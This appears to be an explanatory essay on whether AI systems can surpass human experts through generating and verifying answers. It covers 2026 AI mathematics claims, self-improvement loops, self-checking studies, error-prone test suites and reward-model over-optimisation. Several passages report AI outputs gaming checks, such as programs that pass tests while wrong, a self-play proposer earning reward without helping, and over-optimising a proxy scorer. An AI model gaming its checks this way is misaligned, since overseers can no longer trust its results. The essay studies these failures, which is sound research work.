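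OpenAI gave a total this time, but it didn't publish the problems on which the model failed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that it should, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Several mathematicians also suggested that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's inquiry about this. If the mathematicians are right, part of the release answers questions that no person had tried to answer, and going past the best human results is easy on such questions.

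That can't be true of the whole release. It includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed solution to an operator algebra problem from the 1940s.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. For the rest, OpenAI needed another way to tell good proofs from bad ones, and it acknowledged that some might contain errors. A day after releasing the manuscripts, it withdrew three. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

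Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because experts could have read only a small share of the release in so short a time. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

Other mathematicians couldn't follow the manuscripts, so they couldn't judge them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The result removed some technical difficulties in his own work, but nobody had verified it by late November, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

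The gain in this release probably came mostly from a stronger generator. OpenAI says that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is too little for thousands of long attempts at each problem. But OpenAI has not published the model or its prompts, so nobody outside the company can test this.

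### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

OpenAI had made a larger claim a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award, asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

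People were working towards the same result. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress he had made with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing, Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports. OpenAI denied the allegations. It later credited both men for concurrent work on a related problem, the forced Euler equations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

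Whoever is right, the case shows that published papers can be a misleading baseline. OpenAI's proof went far beyond published work, but perhaps not so far beyond what Buckmaster and Alpöge already had. If the $15 million figure is right, it would pay for about 7,500 attempts at $2,000 each, the cost OpenAI reported for each of its August results. The proof could then owe much to selection or search, and if the allegation about ideas is right, it also owes much to other people's insight.

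A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper could therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

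OpenAI's next claim about a Millennium Prize Problem led to a dispute over whether the theorem it proved was the one people wanted, which a proof checker can't settle. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The 1,147-page proof stayed private until late November, while a committee of five physicists examined it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a blog at Columbia University, objects that the committee mostly checked that the Lean version agrees with the written claims. It also denies that the result solves half of the prize problem.

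### The Riemann hypothesis

The best example of a result beyond everything people had collectively found is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859 and which concerns how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code.

The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof are correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They had run several independent proof checkers on the code. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to read it all. Although the proof has been verified, no human yet fully understands it, the Oxford mathematician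 James Maynard noted, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude's share of the proof is harder to determine. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he found a substitute for the technique, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

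Caraiani's point is fair, but it applies to nearly every modern proof. This case is limited as evidence because a person chose the problem and the approach, so it doesn't show how often Claude would succeed working alone.

Campbell's objection is easier to answer here than in the other cases. Mathematicians had been guessing and checking for 167 years, so H was very large. Alpöge and Claude either made more attempts than all those mathematicians or made better ones, and the second seems much more likely. But the generation-verification argument was meant to work even if a model's typical attempt is no better than a person's, so a proof that came from better attempts is only weak evidence that the argument works.

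## Models that check and train on their own outputs

Selecting among samples doesn't change the model, so getting a second good answer takes another thousand samples. Premise 4 of the argument is about making the gain last by training the model on the outputs that passed the check, so that later samples are more likely to pass too.

In the self-improvement loop, a model first generates many answers to each of many problems. A verifier checks the answers, and the developers discard the ones that fail. They train the model to give the remaining answers a higher probability, much as its first training raised the probability of human text. The next round starts from the retrained model.

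### What training adds to selection

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts (the numbers here are invented). Someone who wants a 95% chance of a correct solution has to draw and check about 3,000 samples. If training on the correct samples raises the success rate to 5%, about 60 samples are enough.

Training can also help with problems the model has never solved. Suppose a problem needs two techniques, and the model uses each in one attempt out of 1,000. If the two are independent, it solves the problem once in a million attempts, so 3,000 samples will almost certainly contain no solution. But each technique may be enough to solve some easier problems. If training on those makes the model use one technique in 5% of attempts and the other in 2%, it will solve the harder problem once in 1,000 attempts, and 3,000 samples will probably include a solution.

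In the ideal case, the gains from each round multiply. Suppose each round draws 100 samples per problem and makes one sample from the new model as good as the best of 100 from the previous model. After two rounds, one sample is as good as the best of 10,000 from the original model, and after three, the best of a million, although the loop has drawn only 300 samples per problem. Real training falls far short of this because 300 samples rarely contain a one-in-a-million answer. To produce one, the model has to learn what the good answers to thousands of problems have in common, and it may just memorise the answers instead.

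In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described an early form of this idea, called expert iteration, and tried it on the board game Hex. A neural network suggested moves, a tree search used the suggestions to find better moves, and the researchers trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network then guided the next search.

In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a version for language models. The model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

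Both methods used a check from outside the model, since the rules of Hex decide who won and STaR had an answer key. Unsolved problems have no answer key. People can mark the answers instead, but that is expensive and works less well once a model is better than the people marking. A stronger model could do the marking, but that isn't possible for the strongest model. Many researchers have therefore tried letting the model mark its own work.

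### Measuring what a model gains by checking itself

Song and colleagues measured the gap as J(reweighted f) − J(f), the gain in the generator's average score when its answers are reweighted using a verifier. The reweighted generator multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight based on the verifier's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With a pass/fail verifier, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones.

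For example, suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It then accepts 36 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 50% and the measured gap is 10 percentage points. If it accepted 90% of both, the gap would be zero.

The researchers focused on informative scores, one of their three conditions for improvement alongside answers that vary in quality and faithful retraining. They used models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. One judging method was multiple choice, in which the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In other methods, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score out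 of ten, or picked the better of two answers in a knockout tournament.

The table shows results for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2 model. Each cell gives the accuracy of all the answers, followed by the change in percentage points after the model filtered them.

| Parameters | School mathematics | Trivia | Small sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% (+0.2) | 6.5% (−0.1) | 0.7% (−0.1) |
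| 1.5 billion | 48.8% (+1.3) | 13.9% (0.0) | 0.6% (0.0) |
| 7 billion | 76.4% (+2.4) | 29.1% (+0.8) | 2.1% (−0.1) |
| 72 billion | 81.7% (+2.5) | 41.5% (+0.3) | 8.8% (+17.0) |

The gains in mathematics were modest and depended on the checking method. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model gained 1.8 points with written verdicts but lost 5.6 points with one multiple-choice setting. When models gave scores out of ten, the most common score was ten. Combining methods helped, probably because the methods made different mistakes. Three methods separately raised the largest Qwen-2 model's score by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7.

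The researchers also measured the relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room left for improvement. A two-point gain is a tenth of that room for a model at 80% and only a fortieth for a model at 20%. With written scores, the relative gap grew steadily as training computation increased, but the plain gap did not. They concluded that small models can't improve themselves, although their results are mixed. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points on school mathematics with one multiple-choice setting and lost 6.6 with another.

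In experiments that paired different models, the generation-verification gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. A bigger generator makes fewer mistakes, and the rest are harder to spot. Using a small model to check a large one sometimes gave no gain.

On trivia, no model gained as much as one point, and one lost 2.3. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact or didn't, so checking its answer adds almost nothing. However, all the trivia figures come from the multiple-choice method, which was the less reliable method in mathematics.

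On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, only some of the largest models improved substantially. Filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model, from 8.8% to 25.8%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters went from 1.7% to about 7%, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of the same size got slightly worse. The researchers guess that most models' training text contained examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudokus.

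A short program could check the twelve rows, columns and boxes of these grids without error, so filtering with it would leave only correct grids. The generation-verification gap existed, but most of the models checked too poorly to use it.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a clear gap between generating and verifying facts. The researchers invented 150 facts that no model could have seen before, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. At intervals, they asked each model to state the fact, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one.

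When trained on invented facts, the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. In most of them, the gap closed with enough training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models soon lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts but kept much more of their ability to recognise them. The amount of training a fact gets therefore seems to matter a great deal, since it could be enough for recognition but too little for recall.

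Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern in large commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when someone proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Given one right score and one wrong score, the model accepts only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. More reasoning before answering did not meaningfully change how often models recalled a fact, which makes sense because reasoning can't recover an old basketball score.

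This seems to contradict the near-zero gaps on trivia, but the two studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the models wrong answers written by someone else. In a self-improvement loop, the wrong answers come from the model itself, so it already finds them plausible. A model that writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably also accept Sydney when checking, even if it would reject Lagos.

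Their test on the American pop chart supports this explanation. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten, and they did worst when the song was one week off.

A model that is good at recognising correct answers can still fail when it has to search for them. Suppose a model listed 1,000 plausible scores for one game, only one of them right, and checked each with the accuracy GPT 5.4 showed. It would accept about 120 wrong scores and, most of the time, the right one. Choosing between two answers is much easier than finding the right one among a thousand. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n or self-improvement, so it is still unclear how much a loop could gain from this kind of recognition.

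When the researchers changed a fact in the training sentences, the models started giving the new answer but still accepted the old one too. Such a model can't use its own judgments to remove the outdated answer.

### When models write better than they check

Models are sometimes better at producing work than at judging it. People can usually judge a kind of work before they can produce it, and West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tested whether this holds for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models and paid online workers did 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising an article or continuing a conversation, once by writing an answer and once by picking the right answer from several.

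On ten of the 13 sets, at least one model beat the workers at writing but did worse than them at picking. Both models did so on seven sets. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story about people who spent years sketching designs for a house, then said, when asked, that the story mentioned only one design.

The models did especially badly when the wrong options were only subtly wrong. On a set of summaries, GPT-4 picked the right one every time when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle mistakes. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

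This is a warning for self-checking, because a better generator makes subtler mistakes, but it doesn't measure the gap as Song defines it. A positive gap requires only that a model pick better than chance among its own samples, which it can do even if it is worse than people at picking the right answer. The workers were also not experts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to current models.

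### Why the gains ran out

Song and colleagues then ran the whole loop repeatedly on school mathematics, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The measured gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it didn't last noticeably longer in larger models. This took one round with multiple-choice verdicts and about four on harder competition problems.

Some of the early improvement came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. After the first round, two of the smaller models did better than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had learned to put the final answer in the format the test required. Comparing only the scores before and after training would have made this look like self-improvement.

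The retrained models were right more often on a single attempt, but with many attempts at each problem they were less likely to get at least one right. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in coverage. The reason is easier to see with two invented questions:

- On question A, 40% of the model's answers are right, and it accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.
- On question B, 10% of its answers are right, but it accepts 50% of those and 80% of the wrong ones, because the wrong answer looks more convincing.

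If training reproduces the filtered answers exactly and the acceptance rates never change, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. That ratio is 1.5 for question A and 0.625 for question B.

| Rounds | Right on A | Right on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.5% | 28% |
| 2 | 60% | 4.2% | 32% |
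| 3 | 69% | 2.6% | 36% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 0.1% | 49% |

The average nearly doubles, but over ten rounds the chance that 100 samples include a right answer to question B falls from almost certain to about 10%. Unsolved problems are probably more like question B, since a right answer that nobody has thought of is likely to look odd to a model trained on human ideas.

Eventually the model gives only the answer its own checks favour. Those checks then rate all its samples about the same, so selecting among them no longer helps and the measured gap is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

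In the experiments this happened faster than in the table, probably because real models judge more consistently. When Song and colleagues had a model judge the same answer 64 times, the larger models mostly gave the same verdict every time. If a checker always rejects a certain answer, the first round removes it and the second has no further effect on it.

There is also a more general limit, known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. Processing data can't add information about where the data came from. What is true affects what people write, what they write determines what the model learns, and the model then produces both the answers and the verdicts. Information about what is true can be lost at any of these stages, and later stages can't recover it. For example, if nobody wrote down how a coin landed, a model guessing the result will be right only half the time, however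 many times it checks its guesses.

### Making existing knowledge cheaper to reach

The inequality doesn't rule out all self-improvement. The definition of pi determines its billionth digit, but finding that digit still takes a lot of computation. A loop can't discover how the coin landed, but it might do some of the computation needed to get from a question to its answer.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening. They assume a model is better at scoring answers than at producing good ones, and define sharpening as any process that shifts the model's probability towards the answers it scores highest. Their theory mostly uses a simple score, the probability the model gives to the complete answer.

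Software that picks the most likely word at each step can miss a model's most probable answer. Suppose the model begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it chooses evenly among ten explanations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "No" it gives the same explanation nine times out of ten, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. The software starts with "Yes" because that is the more likely first word, so it never reaches the 36% answer.

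Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy because it only takes multiplication, but finding the most probable answer is as hard as the hardest problems in NP in the worst case. So a model has a generation-verification gap with respect to its own probabilities.

To sharpen a model, developers can draw, say, 50 answers to each question, keep the most probable one and train the model on it. Once the most probable answer has a probability above 50%, taking the most likely word at each step is guaranteed to produce it, because each of its words has a probability above 50% given the words before it. Developers then need to generate only one answer to each question instead of 50.

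The number of samples that sharpening needs depends on how rarely the model gives the best answer at the start. Huang and colleagues take 1 divided by the probability of the best answer and average it over the questions. If that probability is one in ten for half the questions and one in a million for the other half, the average is about 500,000, almost all of it from the second half. They proved that, in the worst case, any method that relies on drawing and scoring samples needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to this average, so premise 3 still applies to the loop. They also proved that a method that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement, but only for models with a special mathematical structure.

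The experiments drew up to 50 answers per question from several small and medium-sized models. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones for every combination of model and task tested. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. More samples sometimes made the results worse, in one case because short answers have higher probabilities, so the selected answers left out the reasoning.

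The researchers then did one round of training on the selected answers. The accuracy of Microsoft's Phi3.5-Mini rose by 19% on MATH (relative to its earlier score), by 12% on a set of logic questions and by 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of almost 6 either way. The researchers reported results for the best version saved during each training run, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than a developer would get without an answer key for choosing the version.

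This is decent evidence that a closed loop can make a model more reliable, but poor evidence that it can make the model better than people. The most probable answer from a human-like prior is roughly the most typical human answer, so where most people make the same mistake, sharpening towards that answer would make the model repeat the mistake more reliably. A score based on the model's judgement of an argument might favour an unusual answer, but the score would only be as good as that judgement.

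### Verdicts from outside

Song and colleagues repeated the loop with the 7-billion-parameter model and a fixed checker to see why the variety of answers had fallen. The model's chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts did not fall when the checker was the answer key, but it fell much as before when the checker was the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model checked answers more accurately, but it still accepted a wrong answer on some questions, and the smaller model converged on that answer.

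In the invented example, an answer key would accept every right answer to question B and no wrong ones. The model would then train only on the 10% of samples that are right, and its accuracy on B could rise from 10% to nearly 100% in a single round. Unlike the model's own verdicts, the key provides a reason to prefer the less convincing answer.

A laboratory measurement or a proof checker can serve as the outside check in place of an answer key. A measurement brings in information that may not exist anywhere in the training text. A proof checker applies rules of logic that already settle whether a proof is valid, and a model may have read those rules many times. But if the model can't apply them reliably over 10,000 lines, it still learns something from the verdict that it couldn't dependably have worked out. That is how AlphaProof could learn from proofs it had generated.

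A loop with an outside checker can also stop improving the model. It needs some correct samples to learn from, and new problems once the model solves the old ones every time. An outside checker that makes mistakes can mislead the model, just as the model's own verdicts can. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it use existing ones more reliably.

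### A loop that sets its own problems

A model can write practice problems whose answers a computer can check, so that it doesn't have to judge its own answers. In *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero*, two systems from 2025, one copy of a model set problems and another tried to solve them. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to prepare a model for one particular programming problem, without checking its answers to that problem.

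The experiment trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as a proposer and a solver. The proposer reads the target problem and writes a related one, along with a program that solves it. The computer runs that program on test inputs and records the outputs, and the proposer rewrites the problem to match what the program does. The solver tries the new problem without seeing the program, and earns a reward if its own program matches the recorded outputs on every test.

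The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds. This keeps the problems close to the limit of what the solver can do.

For example, one target problem was to find the greatest common divisor of certain groups of numbers in a list. One practice problem was to find the largest number that divides at least K items in a list, and another was to count how many items each divisor goes into. Each used part of what the target problem needed.

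The researchers tested the method on recent contest problems that the original model solved at least once, but in fewer than 70% of 512 attempts. Without any check on the final answers, self-play raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points. It also beat rejection sampling, majority voting and a method that improves the prompt at every checker strength they tried.

When the right answer was the model's most common one, majority voting did slightly better than self-play. When it was only the second most common, voting mostly failed, but self-play still often succeeded, because practising on related problems had moved the model away from its most common wrong answer. Voting can't do this, and having the model check its own answers often fails to.

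The computer ran the programs, so the results could correct the model if it was wrong about what its code did. The loop was therefore not fully closed, but nothing outside the model checked whether the practice problems were useful for the target.

Even so, most of the improvement came in the first ten training steps, and then the results levelled off. On problems that the original model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer, the average gain was about zero. That is far from the hypothetical jump from one success in a million to one in a thousand, and rarely solved problems matter most for surpassing people. The experiment used one small model and one kind of task, so the 10% threshold could be much lower elsewhere.

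Yoshiyama and colleagues also warn that with longer training, the proposer can learn to write problems that earn a high reward without helping on the target, and the solver can end up writing nearly the same answer every time. They think problems that the original model almost never solves will probably need outside information or a much stronger search.

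## What happens when the checker makes mistakes

A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, but most verifiers make mistakes. Software tests miss bugs, and people and models accept arguments that only look sound. With a verifier like that, each extra sample adds a chance of finding a correct answer but also a chance of accepting a wrong one.

### The success formula

Suppose a system draws samples one at a time and submits the first one that its verifier accepts. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, τ (tau) the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. Each sample has probability a = τp of being correct and passing the check, and probability f(1 − p) of being wrong and passing it. Its total probability of passing is s = a + f(1 − p).

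To submit a correct answer on the third sample, for example, the system has to reject two samples and then accept a correct one, which happens with probability (1 − s)²a. Adding up these probabilities for all n samples gives the chance of success:

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n)

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds if the system checks all n samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The factor 1 − (1 − s)^n is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The factor a/s, the precision ceiling, is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It doesn't depend on n, so drawing more samples can't raise the success rate above it.

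With p = 1%, τ = 90% and f = 1%, a is 0.9% and s is 1.89%, so the ceiling is 48%.

| Samples | Coverage | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 41% | 45% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 48% | 52% |

This verifier rejects 99% of wrong answers, but there are 99 wrong answers for every correct one, so about as many wrong answers as correct ones get through. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are the odds before checking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by τ/f. Here they are 1/99 × 90, or 10 to 11. A ceiling of 90% would require τ/f to be about 900, or higher if correct answers were rarer.

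Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), rejecting nine correct answers out of ten only makes the system draw ten times as many samples. Suppose a stricter verifier accepts half as many correct answers as the one in the table but only a tenth as many wrong ones. The ceiling rises from 48% to 82%, and the system needs about 550 samples instead of 160 for a 95% chance of accepting something. This supports Christiano's policy of sending back any work that is hard to follow, as long as the generator can make the extra attempts.

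### Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

In *Inference Scaling FLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling for software tests on two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The tests that come with each collection served as the verifier. The researchers then used a much larger set of tests, which they treated as the truth, to check which accepted programs really worked.

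One exercise is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that did this but also rounded every number down to a whole number. The program passed the standard tests, which contain only whole numbers, and failed the larger set, which includes numbers such as 0.5 and 2.5.

Accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Some of these models had a precision ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have caught up even with unlimited samples. Brown and colleagues had found that weaker models could overtake GPT-4o with enough samples, but they counted a problem as solved whenever any sample was correct. Most of the difference came from exercises with poor tests, so improving those tests would probably remove much of it.

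Stroebl and colleagues then calculated how many attempts a system should make when wrong programs do harm. The system gained one point for submitting a correct program, lost a fixed number of points for a wrong one, and got nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even though making an attempt didn't lose any points. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

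This seems odd at first, because the formula never gives a limit of five for a single problem. With a penalty of c points, a submission is worthwhile on average only if more than c/(1 + c) of accepted answers are correct, which is 80% when c is 4. At that penalty, every extra attempt helps if the ceiling for the problem is above 80%, and every attempt does harm if it is below.

The limit comes from mixing easy and hard problems. Suppose the verifier in the table checks answers to a collection in which half the problems have p = 50% and half have p = 1%, so the ceilings are 99% and 48%. With five attempts per problem, the system solves 94% of the easy problems and submits answers to only 9% of the hard ones. Its average score is 0.38 points, the highest for any number of attempts. With 100 attempts, it gains little more on the easy problems but submits answers to 85% of the hard ones, and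 the average falls to −0.22 points.

The share of wrong submissions grew steeply for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and slowly for Meta's older Code Llama models, which could therefore use many more attempts when penalties were low. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. These models are now old and the exercises were simple, so the limit of five is a poor guide to current systems. The reasoning still applies to any checker that makes mistakes.

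### Better generators make subtler mistakes

Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that the tests accept, which is f in the formula, and found that it moves in the opposite direction. On the HumanEval exercises, f was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, f had a strong positive correlation with accuracy. The two papers seem to contradict each other because both call their measure the "false positive rate".

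A stronger model's accepted programs can be wrong less often even when the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90% of the time (these accuracies are invented), and the tests accept every correct program. Out of 1,000 programs by the weak model, 100 are correct and about 14 of the 900 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Out of 1,000 by the strong model, 900 are correct and 31 of the 100 wrong ones pass, so 3% of the accepted programs are wrong.

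The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, probably because its programs handle ordinary inputs well and fail only on unusual ones. This hardly matters on easy exercises, where the strong model makes few mistakes. But anyone trying to surpass the best humans will want a strong generator and will give it problems it rarely solves. If p is 1%, the ceiling is 40% with the weak model's f and 3% with the strong model's.

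Iyengar found a partial remedy for verifiers that give scores. The verifiers were 19 reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is, and each accepted answers above a certain score. Sixteen of them accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce. This remedy doesn't work for a fixed set of tests, which has no passing score to adjust.

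### When more judges lower the ceiling

Taking the majority vote of several unreliable judges can greatly reduce errors if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a majority of nine accepts 99.9% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones.

Language models used as judges have learned from similar text, so the same wrong answers tend to fool many of them. Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of a model's answers are correct. Of the correct answers, 90% convince every judge and 10% convince none. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of convincing each judge, and the rest have a 5% chance.

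A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and the ceiling is 56%. A very large panel accepts any answer that most judges would accept, so it accepts all the wrong answers in the convincing group, which make up 60% of all wrong answers. It accepts no more correct answers than one judge does, so the ceiling falls to 50%.

Adding judges lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. In Iyengar's other example, each correct answer convinces each judge 60% of the time, so the panel accepts every correct answer. The ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers than one judge would.

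With real judges, majority voting can lower the ceiling or raise it. Iyengar used published answers by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and verdicts on them from eight other models. On 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, although the average ceiling barely moved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions, and the average rose from 57% to 64%.

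With few samples, checking can make results worse. In one of Iyengar's tests, a model made one attempt to fix each of 492 software issues, and a second model estimated the chance that each fix was right. Submitting only fixes rated at least 50% likely to be right reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar sensibly advises trying the options on a small set of problems with known answers before choosing one, but nobody has such a set for problems beyond the human frontier, and error rates from easier problems may not carry over.

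### Scores instead of verdicts

When a verifier scores candidates, the system can submit the one with the highest score. How much this improves the result depends on how closely the scores track true quality.

The simplest assumption is that score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ (rho), meaning that each follows a bell curve and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a candidate's quality is ρ times its score plus a random part unrelated to the score. The random part still averages zero when the highest-scoring candidate is picked, so best-of-n gains, on average, exactly ρ times as much as it would with a perfect scorer.

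If a scorer's ratings have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with true quality, the sample it rates highest out of a thousand is about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, compared with 3.2 for a perfect scorer. A perfect scorer would reach 1.6 with about 12 samples. With a million samples, the imperfect scorer does about as well as a perfect one with 80.

In the earlier comparison, the best of a million attempts by an equally good model beat the best of 10,000 people by about one standard deviation, but only with a perfect scorer. If scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, the top-scoring attempt would only match the best person, and at lower correlations it would fall short.

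### Over-optimisation

In that model, more samples always help at least a little, but in practice, picking the top-scoring answer from more samples can make the result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-3 family, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, using 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then selected answers using a small model's scores and scored those answers with the large model. As they selected more strongly for high scores from the small model, those scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

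They measured how hard they were selecting by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the true reward closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The term αd is the gain from a useful score, and βd² is the loss from trusting it too far. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still worked when they later selected from 60,000.

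The formula implies a slow decline for best-of-n, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at about 150 samples, the answer selected from about 24 million would be no better than one chosen at random. The 24 million figure is only an illustration, because it extrapolates far beyond the experiment.

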